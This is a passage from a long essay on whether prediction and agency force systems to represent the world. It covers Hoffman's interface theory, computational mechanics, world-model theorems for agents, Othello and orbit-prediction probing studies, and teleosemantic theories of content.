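Prediction is one kind of success among many, and the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has argued that selection for success tends to produce perceptions that do not mirror the world. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where icons are useful because they hide the machine's inner workings. *The Interface Theory of Perception* summarises simulations in which accurate perceptions were never fitter than equally complex perceptions tuned to fitness, and were usually less fit. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) adds a theorem that maximising expected payoff without estimating the true state of the world does consistently better than estimating that state first.

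*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the argument with a frog whose eggs hatch only in pools that are neither too fresh nor too salty. If the frog can have only a few different percepts, it does best to use them to tell how good a pool is for eggs. The freshest and saltiest pools will then look the same to it.

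This conclusion is compatible with the theorem about prediction. The difference between the freshest and saltiest pools doesn't matter for the frog's single task, so a good code can merge them, just as a system can merge sunny and cloudy days in the ferry log. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* proves a more general result for a perceptual code that serves any mixture of tasks, with Hoffman's conclusion as the single-task case. Such a code has no avoidable error if it merges only states that every task in the mixture treats alike.

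Berke and colleagues point out that animals have many tasks. If the frog also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water, it will go hungry unless it can tell the freshest pools from the saltiest. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* makes a similar point about an animal whose needs change. If its perception is tuned to Wednesday's needs, it may be unable to tell on Thursday that 75 units of something is now the right amount and 25 is badly wrong.

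To test the idea, Berke and colleagues simulated the evolution of agents that chose among eleven levels of a resource. Each agent saw every level as either red or green. A task was a curve that assigned a payoff to each level, and the agent always knew which task it was doing. It worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff and chose a resource of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their parent's colour scheme with occasional mutations. The researchers called a colour scheme veridical if it preserved the order of the levels, with all the red levels below all the green ones or the other way round.

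With one task, a non-veridical scheme dominated after 1,500 generations in 92% of simulations. With 200 tasks, most simulations ended with a veridical scheme, and with 2,000 tasks, 97% did. The variety of the tasks also mattered. With just two tasks whose payoff curves overlapped by only about a tenth, every simulation ended with a veridical scheme. Veridical schemes dominated in these cases even though about 99% of the possible colour schemes are non-veridical, which heavily biased both the starting population and the mutations against veridical ones.

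However, "veridical" means something quite weak here. The most successful agents saw the lowest five or six of the eleven resource levels as one colour and the rest as the other, so they could tell only whether there was a little of the resource or a lot. They lost distinctions that their tasks rewarded. They grouped neighbouring levels together because those levels tended to have similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues accept that if payoffs varied randomly from one level to the next, selection would not favour veridical schemes. So the agents' perception came to match the order of the resource only because their tasks already depended on that order.

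The reply to Hoffman also requires perception to stay the same when goals change. If pools looked different to a hungry frog than to one ready to lay eggs, each way of seeing could be tuned to its own task. Berke and colleagues cite visual illusions as evidence that perception doesn't adapt like this, since two lines can still look unequal after we measure them and find them equal. But they acknowledge that this is controversial and make their conclusion conditional on it. A language model with fixed weights meets the condition more clearly than an animal does, though a model that developers retrain separately for each task doesn't meet it.

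Neither side's results imply that every successful system represents the world in the same way. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that we can't, but they don't see red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that similarities between the representations in brains and artificial networks come from overlapping demands. They reject the idea that all capable systems are converging on one best model of reality, because the differences between species, and between people and networks, are systematic and often useful. Dalla Riva's work on prediction supports a limited form of convergence. Two optimal predictors with the smallest possible codes will group the states of the world in the same way, but only if they trained on the same contexts. The distances between their internal states may still differ.

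### What a predictor must remember

So far the system has received a ready-made code for the weather, but a reader of the log has to infer the weather from the entries. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that James Crutchfield and Karl Young began to develop in the late 1980s, describes what such a reader needs to remember.

The theory applies the same idea to pasts that Dalla Riva applies to states of the world. Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible future:

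P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂) for every future

An optimal predictor must distinguish two pasts only if they give different probabilities for the future. If it doesn't distinguish them, it will make a worse prediction at some point. Physicists call each group of pasts that give the same probabilities a causal state. The least an optimal predictor has to keep track of is which causal state the past belongs to.

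Suppose several ferries are due each day, and each sails or stays in port independently, with the same probabilities as before. At first the reader should give a storm a probability of 1/3. If the first ferry sails, this falls to about 0.05, and if it stays in port, it rises to about 0.82. If one ferry sails and another doesn't, in either order, the probability returns to 1/3. In general, the odds of a storm are

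½ × (1/9)^(s − c)

where s is the number of ferries that have sailed and c is the number of cancellations. All the reader needs to remember is the difference between these two numbers. The order of the entries makes no difference to the future, and neither does their total. The reader also never learns anything about whether it is sunny or cloudy, because the ferries treat both kinds of day alike.

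The three probabilities that an ideal observer of the letter process keeps up to date are called a belief state. With the tables T⁽ˣ⁾ from the rule for updating them, the probability of any future sequence is

P(x₁, …, xₖ | past) = ηT⁽ˣ¹⁾…T⁽ˣᵏ⁾**1**

where η is the belief state. The past appears on the right-hand side only through η, so the belief state contains everything about the past that matters for prediction.

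A belief state can also contain more than prediction requires. Suppose a second reader heard a forecast that made sun much more likely than cloud but did not change the chance of storms. The two readers would have different belief states about the weather but make identical predictions about every ferry. An optimal predictor has to track differences in belief only when they lead to different predictions.

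The theory assumes that the predictor knows the statistics of the process and has unlimited memory. Even in the ferry example, the difference between sailings and cancellations can exceed any fixed limit if the day is long enough, so a system with finite memory would have to approximate it.

The theory also assumes that a system has only a running summary of the past, which is not true of a transformer. In a text that repeats AAB forever, the next letter is A both just after a B and one letter later, so a system could make the same prediction at both points. But the letters after that differ, so a system with only a running summary must record which point it has reached, or it will soon make wrong predictions. A transformer can use all the text in its context for each prediction, so it could recompute its position in the cycle at every step, and its current activation vector need not contain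 the whole belief state. The theory gives researchers a precise pattern to look for in a transformer, but only an experiment can show whether the pattern is there.

### Agents with many goals

The results so far concern systems that predict or perceive. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a comparable result for agents, without assuming that the agents were trained to predict anything. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone are enough to work out how its environment behaves.

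Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states. When an agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action, given its goal and what has happened so far. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

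In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a door handle works 70% of the time. We ask a robot to try the handle ten times and make the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot has to commit to one of these outcomes, and its actions show which it has chosen. When r is 6, a perfect agent bets on more than six openings, which has a probability of about 0.65. When r is 7, it bets on at most seven, which has a probability of about 0.62. An observer who sees the robot switch at 7 can infer that the handle works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With a hundred tries, the range would be only about one percentage point wide.

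Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of how the environment behaves. For an imperfect agent, the error in each estimated probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door handle, if n is 101 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is within about 0.09 of the true probability. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the handle worked once in a thousand tries, the permitted error would be about six times the probability. So these agents, like predictors under pressure to be simple, can ignore things that seldom affect how well they do.

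An agent needs a model only if its goals take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action without containing any information about the probabilities. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

The main theorem does not cover agents that are good at some goals and hopeless at others, as real agents may be. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but they could still recover the environment's probabilities from the agents with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the agent can see the whole state, and shows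 that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

The idea that control requires a model is much older. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, often summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed response as a model, but a device that does the same thing in every state would also qualify. The newer theorem avoids this problem because the model it recovers can predict what the environment will do.

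Still, "contain" means only that someone could reconstruct the model by observing what the agent would do under many different goals. The proof holds for any design, so it would cover an enormous table that listed an action for every goal and every history. No part of that table would have to resemble the environment the way a rat's place cells resemble an arena. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model, for instance to plan, or settle what the agent knows.

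### Why encoding is not yet meaning

These theorems concern which states of the world a system distinguishes, and do not determine what its codes mean or whether they mean anything. Suppose a predictor of the ferry log uses one code for storms and another for all other days. The second code might mean that there is no storm, or that the ferry will probably sail, or nothing at all. The code loses no predictive accuracy in any of these cases. Dalla Riva also proves that swapping the labels of a code does not affect how well a system can do, provided it adjusts its responses to match. As with the backwards dial, something outside the theorem has to determine which code stands for storms.

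A deeper gap is that Dalla Riva's formula has no account of error. It takes the code to be whatever the system assigns to each state. If the system assigns its fair-weather code to stormy days, we may want to say that it is mistaken about the weather. The formula treats this simply as a code that groups stormy days with fair ones, and calculates the resulting loss. That loss doesn't make the code false. We could call it false only if we had some independent reason to say that the fair-weather code was supposed to occur on fair days alone.

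The model that Richens and colleagues recover from an agent cannot be badly wrong, because their theorem applies only to agents that succeed. They also describe a version that allows for mistaken agents. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, accurate or not, the same procedure recovers that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model that could be wrong, which is what a theory of content has to explain.

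## What has been found inside systems trained to predict?

The theorems concern which differences a successful predictor's outputs must depend on. Researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it has internal states that correspond to those differences and whether it uses them. They mostly rely on two methods, probing and intervention.

### Reading a state and changing it

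To probe a network, researchers collect its activation vectors while it processes many inputs, and record a fact about each input, such as whether a sentence is about the past. They train a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict that fact from the vector alone, and test it on new inputs. The linear map from the letter network's 64 numbers to an observer's probabilities was a probe.

A successful probe shows that the vectors carry information about the fact. That is enough for them to represent it in the permissive sense of "represent", and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on such a view nothing special prevents a language model from representing the world. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a very mild assumption, a language model's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the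 sentence itself. A powerful enough probe could therefore work out the grammar from scratch, and we would learn little about the network from its success. Researchers guard against this by using simple probes, often linear ones, and by running the same probe on an untrained network.

Even a simple probe can find information that the network does not use. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network whose inner state has two parts. The first part matches the world, but the rest of the network uses only the second. A probe would find the match, yet deleting the first part would leave every output unchanged.

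When a probe can read a fact from a network's internal vectors, only intervention directly tests whether the network uses that fact. Researchers alter a vector so that the probe gives a different answer, run the rest of the network from the altered vector, and check whether the output changes as it would if the fact had been different.

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a state in a language model represents a property. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the first two are that the state must bear information about the property and that the system must use that information to perform its task. The third concerns misrepresentation, because Harding wants representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* omits the third criterion,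 arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. A probe can test the first criterion and an intervention can test the second, but it is less obvious what experiment would test the third.

### The Othello network

The best-known experiments use the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so knowing who placed it is not enough to tell who owns it.

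In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of the squares played. A program generated the games by picking legal moves at random, so they contained no strategy. The network was trained only to predict the next move. It was not given the rules or a picture of the board, and its 60 input symbols did not indicate which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

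The team then trained probes to read from the network's vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Slightly more complex, nonlinear probes cut the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on the untrained network, so the probe's extra power doesn't explain its success.

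To intervene, Li and colleagues stopped the network partway through its computation and picked a disc to flip. They adjusted the vector in small steps until the probe classified the disc as the opposite colour. They had to repeat this at several layers, because later layers still received unaltered information about the game and partly undid the change. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If ten moves were legal, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it, both measured against the altered board.

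The researchers also tried 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the average was even lower, at 0.06 errors. Memorisation can't explain this result, which makes it stronger than the first, because no game in training could have led to these boards. The network seems to compute the legal moves from internal states that stand in for the discs.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why the linear probes had failed. The network predicts Black's and White's moves in turn, and the rules treat both players alike, so it only needs to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. Their linear probes classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with up to 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" never exceeded 75%. Converting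 "mine" into "black" means reversing the answer on every other move, which a linear probe cannot do. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy for the "mine" and "yours" labels, rising from 90.8% to 99.5% through the layers.

The new coding also made interventions simpler. Adding a single vector in the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer flipped a disc and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Nanda and colleagues could also "erase" a disc by pushing in the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors. The first team had found a real match but described it by disc colour, as a spectator would. If these states have content at all, "this disc belongs to the player about to move" is a better candidate for it than "this disc is black".

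However, the board explains only part of the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which a probe could read every square correctly, and the earliest at which the predicted moves were all correct. If the network always worked out the moves from the board, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. But from about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board. This became more common towards the end, when most of the remaining empty squares may be legal moves anyway. The network probably has shortcuts for these positions. It still uses the board, since flipping discs late in the game changed its predictions almost as reliably as before.

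Later work suggests that the result doesn't depend on one network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Llama 2, on Othello. All of them reached up to 99% accuracy in matching their states to the board without supervision, and they learned very similar features.

### Colour, place and time

In Othello, researchers know exactly what the "world" is. For models trained on ordinary text, they have looked for matches between the models' internal states and well-understood domains such as colour and geography. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues gave three language models prompts containing colour words and compared the resulting vectors with a standard three-dimensional system for describing how colours look. Words for similar colours, such as violet and purple, tended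 to produce similar vectors. The match was statistically significant but modest.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of place and time in the language models Llama 2 and Pythia. When a prompt named a landmark or an event, a linear probe could estimate its location or date from the model's activations. The vectors for events lay in date order along some directions in the space of activations.

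These are matches between a model's states and the world, but as Williams stresses, a match does not show that the model exploits it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also point out that counts of which words appear near which others already contain a rough linear model of geography and of many social relations. A map inside a language model might therefore come from the statistics of its text, with the network contributing little. The model could still use the map, but the case that training had created it would be weaker.

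There is better evidence that networks use information about a simpler property, sentiment. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single unit whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the network wrote negative reviews when Radford's team fixed this unit at zero, and positive ones when they fixed it at one. A later paper questioned how important the unit is for prediction, and it certainly doesn't determine the next character by itself, but it does at least affect the tone of what the network writes.

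Some of what predictors track has much less to do with the world outside the text. Dalla Riva cites a 2025 study of a language model whose internal states track the number of characters in the current line, which helps the model predict where the line will break.

### A network that predicts orbits

The most serious contrary evidence comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses, but could not explain why they had that shape. Isaac Newton explained it with laws of force and motion that also apply to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits learns laws like Newton's.

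They simulated ten million sequences of planetary motion, each from a different solar system with one to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens, then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Vafa and colleagues retrained copies of the network on small new tasks instead of reading its states. They reasoned that a few examples never determine how to continue, so how a system generalises from them reveals what it has learned to treat as similar. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise according to the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. They made 100 small datasets of quantities calculated from these variables and retrained a copy on each. The copies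 often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

They also retrained the network to predict the force of gravity, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five separate samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. A simpler learner that received the true masses and positions led to the correct law every time.

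Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and retrained networks on a small sample of games with these labels. One score measured how consistently a network gave the same answer for different move sequences that lead to the same board. Another measured how well it distinguished between different boards. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained transformer that learned only the new task scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game had therefore not improved the first score and had lowered the second. In the other four network designs, it raised the first score and lowered the second.

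The networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When the team retrained them to output the whole board, they often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves. Dalla Riva's theorem makes this less surprising, since the original training scored the networks only on the next move. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, but a transformer can reread the list of earlier moves when the difference starts to matter.

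These results can be consistent with the earlier ones on Othello because the two kinds of test measure different things. An intervention shows what a network uses for the task it was trained on, while retraining changes the network's weights and shows which features it picks up most readily on a new task. A network could predict moves from states that track the discs and still rely on something else when it learns arbitrary labels. The probes are also less accurate for whole boards than for single squares. If a probe classifies 99.6% of squares correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right about 77% of the time.

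The force test also has a weakness. In the main simulation, the planets are so much lighter than their star that a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit. The training data therefore contained almost no information about a planet's mass, although the force on the planet depends on it. A system could predict the orbits perfectly without using that mass. But this can't explain all of the failures. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet, which cancels out its mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion, and it did no better.

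Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept these results but trace them to the way the network received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random vector, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues probed the original network's vectors for the bins, the best linear fit to the true coordinates scored only 0.86. A circular orbit plotted with these vectors broke up into four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map can't reliably calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

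The network learns the map better with more data and worse with more bins. In small experiments with waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes this problem, but small errors then build up from one prediction to the next. Adding noise to the training data largely prevents this buildup.

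With that fixed, what the network learned depended on how many of the planet's past positions it was given. With a long series, it fitted an ellipse to the positions and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. With only the most recent positions, it developed states that matched the gravitational force. Over a short enough interval, Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its last two, so a few recent positions are enough to calculate the force but too few to fit an ellipse well.

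I think the most important result of the exchange for a theory of meaning is that two networks can learn to predict the same planets while their states match different things, one the shape of the orbit and the other the force behind it. Training a network to predict well doesn't determine which of these its states will match. The Keplerian network's states still match something real, because planets do move in ellipses. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a world model that the researcher has specified in advance. The experiments also used fairly small networks trained only on orbits, so we can't infer from them what the much larger models of 2026 have learned about physics.

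### What should count as a world model?

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on the original Othello study, propose a definition that experiments can test. A network's inner state contains a world model if

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for the relevant states of the world w. On the left, φ gives a simplified description of the world, such as who owns each disc. On the right, α turns the world into the network's input, here the list of moves. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into an inner state, and g is a simple function, such as a linear probe, that reads the description off that state. The equation requires the two routes to give the same description. In practice, a close approximation will do.

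They add further conditions because many trivial cases satisfy the equation. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute the description directly from the input. It is *emergent* only if no simple function could compute the description from the output. It is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way the description predicts.

The Othello network does well on all of these. The board is a complicated function of the list of moves, so a linear probe can't read it directly from that list. Different boards can allow the same moves, so the board can't be recovered from the predicted moves either. The interventions show that the network's internal model of the board affects its predictions.

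The letter network that opened this discussion does less well. If η is the ideal observer's probability that the hidden process is now in state A, the probability that the next letter is A is

p = 0.659η + 0.114

Anyone who has the network's prediction can solve this for η. The observer's beliefs can therefore be calculated from the output of any network that predicts the letters well, and it is not surprising to find them one step before the output. The match is not emergent as defined. Shai and colleagues also studied a harder case, where two random digits come before a third that depends on both, and different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next digit. They again found the beliefs inside the network, though spread across several layers. That result is better evidence that networks track more than their next output. In this line of work, the best evidence that networks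 use such internal states is still Abdullah X's experiment, which swapped activations between sequences.

Good performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to meet the definition. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't think it would help to say it has a model of the game. In general-purpose systems, they expect to find at most *local* world models, which work only for a limited range of inputs. A network can also combine a world model with shortcuts, as the Othello network seems to.

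Dalla Riva's Lisp experiment tested only behaviour and did not look for the inner states responsible for it. A follow-up added selection between networks. Each network had a setting for how much of its training code kept its brackets, and networks that were better at telling real code from code with scrambled brackets were more likely to pass their setting on. Over 25 generations, the average setting rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Selecting networks for this ability changed what they learned from training, although they were still trained to predict the next token.

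### Do models converge on one picture of reality?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued that different models' representations become more alike as the models improve, because they all approximate the same underlying reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If prediction leaves so much open, we might instead expect different networks to end up with quite different inner states.

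To compare two networks, researchers give both the same items and measure how similar each network's vectors are for every pair. The networks are aligned if pairs that are similar in one are similar in the other. For example, both might have similar vectors for a dog and a wolf and very different ones for a dog and a teapot. Landau and Keren (2026) report in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Huh and colleagues found more alignment among larger and better models, even when the models had different designs or one had learned from text and the other from images.

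In 2026, Gröger and colleagues showed that some of this alignment is an artefact of network size. Larger networks have more activations, and so more opportunities to match by accident. When they corrected for this, much of the alignment disappeared. What remained was mostly in which items were close neighbours, not in the overall layout. This fits the limited convergence that Dalla Riva's theorem supports.

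The remaining differences may be systematic, whereas we would expect mostly random error if all good systems were approaching one ideal. Bosch and colleagues point out that most vision networks with standard training recognise objects largely by texture, while people rely more on shape. A network's match with the brain also does not always improve as the network gets better at its task.

Who is right matters less for the question of meaning than one might think. Landau and Keren argue that even strong alignment would not determine what the aligned states represent. Suppose two networks both have a state that occurs when they process pictures of dogs, and also when they process pictures of horses in poor light. The networks are perfectly aligned in this respect, but we still don't know whether the state means *dog*, in which case both networks are wrong about the horses, or *dog or badly lit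 horse*, in which case neither is. Finding the same state in a third network would not help us decide between these meanings.

### Can a flipped disc be a mistake?

The Othello interventions show that a network's states can carry information about something it never received directly, and that the network uses this information to predict. This satisfies Harding's first two criteria. Flipping a disc also looks like an ideal test of the third, misrepresentation. After the intervention, the network's state matches a board on which the disc is "mine", although the actual moves make it "yours". The network's predictions follow its state, so they include moves that are illegal on the actual board. The researchers seem to have made the network misrepresent the board.

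This conclusion does not follow from the experiment alone. The *prediction* was bad by the standard of the training objective, but a sceptic can still treat the altered state like the badly cut key. As with the fair-weather code on stormy days, to call the *state* false we need a reason to think it was supposed to occur only when the disc was "mine". More accurate probes or cleaner interventions would not provide that reason, because they show only when the state occurs and what it causes.

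## How does teleosemantics explain content, and how is being optimised for accuracy different?

Teleosemantics builds on the biological sense of "supposed to". A stopped heart is failing to do what it is supposed to do, even though nobody assigned it that function. Similarly, if a state in a frog's brain is supposed to occur only when a fly is nearby, it is false when it occurs without one. The flipped disc in the Othello network would be a mistake for the same reason, provided the network's states have functions and those functions concern discs.

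### What a heart is for

A healthy heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Most defenders of teleosemantics explain the difference by history. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and bred, passing on the genes for such hearts. The noise came with the pumping but didn't help the animals survive or breed. A trait's selected-effects function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait is there now.

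The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an influential definition of function by Karen Neander. An organ's function is to do whatever earlier organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind it. Because this depends on what earlier organs did, an organ can have a function it can't perform. For example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin. Philosophers call functions "normative" because an organ can fail to perform them, but the term doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything about the failure.

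The definition requires selection; it is not enough that an effect keeps a thing in place. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a man who grips a pole and cannot let go because an electric current is running through his body. The current is an effect of his grip and explains why the grip continues, but the grip is not for conducting electricity. The selection also has to be fairly recent. The forelimbs of penguins' distant ancestors evolved for flight, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying. Selection need not act on genes. Defenders of teleosemantics have also appealed to learning and to the spread of ideas through a culture. Whether training a machine counts as selection of this kind, and whether a state could have content without any such history, are separate questions.

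### From function to error

On the simplest causal theory of content, a state represents whatever causes it, so it can never be mistaken. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On this theory, her state means "cat or small fox", so she is right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren raised it using the example of dogs and badly lit horses.

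Functions offer a way to exclude the fox. Suppose the mechanism behind Joan's state has the function of producing it when there is a cat. The fox can still trigger the mechanism, but the mechanism is then not doing what it is for, and the fox forms no part of the content. (Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that functions can account for content at all, an objection that Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, examine.)

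This still doesn't explain why the mechanism's function concerns cats. Ruth Millikan answers this with two mechanisms that selection has fitted to each other. A producer generates the state, and a consumer uses it to guide what happens next. For example, when a beaver senses danger, it acts as the producer by slapping the water with its tail, and nearby beavers, the consumers, dive for cover. Within a single animal, the producer might be part of the visual system and the consumer part of the system that controls movement.

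David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) sets out the general pattern. A consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve some end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. The content of R is the condition C that ensures B brings about E. For the beavers, R is the splash, B is diving, E is escape and C is danger. If a beaver splashes when there is no danger, the splash is false.

None of these terms refers to meaning, so the explanation isn't circular. Papineau allows that the consumer interprets the signal in a sense, but this interpretation consists in acting appropriately, not in having a further thought. This avoids the regress raised by the instrument maker's dial, where each mind would need another mind behind it.

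### Fly, food or small dark moving thing?

Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them. Usually these are flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet or a bit of meat dangled in front of it. A state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap. Philosophers have proposed at least three contents for this state, and each implies that the frog is mistaken in different cases.

| Content of the frog's state | Pellet | Dangled meat | Fly with no nutrients |
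|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fly | False | False | True |
| There is frog food | False | True | False |
| There is something small, dark and moving | True | True | True |

Jerry Fodor argued that functions cannot decide whether a frog's internal state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Suppose the small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond are exactly the flies. We could then describe the state's function equally well as detecting flies or as detecting small, dark, moving things. If the content depends on which description we prefer, it isn't a natural fact about the frog.

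The standard reply is that selection can distinguish between effects that always occur together. Hearts both pump and thump, for example, but only pumping helped them spread. This reply works for the heart but not for the frog. The frog got nutrients by responding to small dark moving things, so both the response and the nutrients helped its detector spread. To choose between them, a theory has to say which link in this causal chain determines the content.

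Millikan bases a state's content on what its consumer, the system that uses the state, needed in order to succeed. The frog's prey-catching system spread because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when there was food where they snapped. The state that triggers the snap therefore means that there is frog food there. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, points out that Millikan first described the content as an edible bug and later as food. The change follows from the theory, since edible bugs helped frogs only by being nutritious.

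Papineau also looks to the consumer but bases content on an earlier effect. If the content is whatever the frog needed for success, it is unclear why it should be food rather than something that fills the stomach or improves the frog's chances of reproducing. Papineau answers that each part of an organism has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. The heart's specific function is to pump, so it has done its job even if the lungs fail and no oxygen reaches the tissues. In the same way, the prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught an insect, even if the frog can't swallow or digest it. So the state means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction. In 2003 Papineau thought the content was indeterminate, because the state seemed to belong equally to a prey-catching, a prey-swallowing and a prey-digesting system. He later assigned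 it to the prey-catching system, because biologists need to mention the signal only when they explain how the catching works.

Both theories can make contents depend on facts that the animal cannot detect. Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show this. A mutation makes some kimu enter a brain state they enjoy when they see red. Every morning, these kimu climb the nearest hill towards the red sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that the area is free of snorf, even though these kimu would walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf.

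Millikan accepts this result. Papineau replies that the story leads us to imagine kimu with general-purpose vision, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. A state that served all these ends might well represent red. If the state never does anything except get kimu out of the valley, it is less strange to say that it represents safety. This reply is plausible for very simple creatures, but it makes the content of a state depend on how many other uses the animal has for it.

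Neander looks instead at what the producer was selected to respond to. Something small, dark and moving causes the frog's visual system to enter the state. The system is not sensitive to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The state therefore means that there is something small, dark and moving, and the kimu's state means red. A drawback is that a healthy frog that fills its stomach with pellets has made no perceptual mistake. Mistakes are still possible, but rarer. For example, frogs with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

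Fred Dretske holds that a state represents what it was recruited to indicate. In his sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and has a probability of one, given the state and normal background circumstances. A state therefore can't indicate a condition that doesn't obtain, but it can have the function of indicating that condition and fail to perform it.

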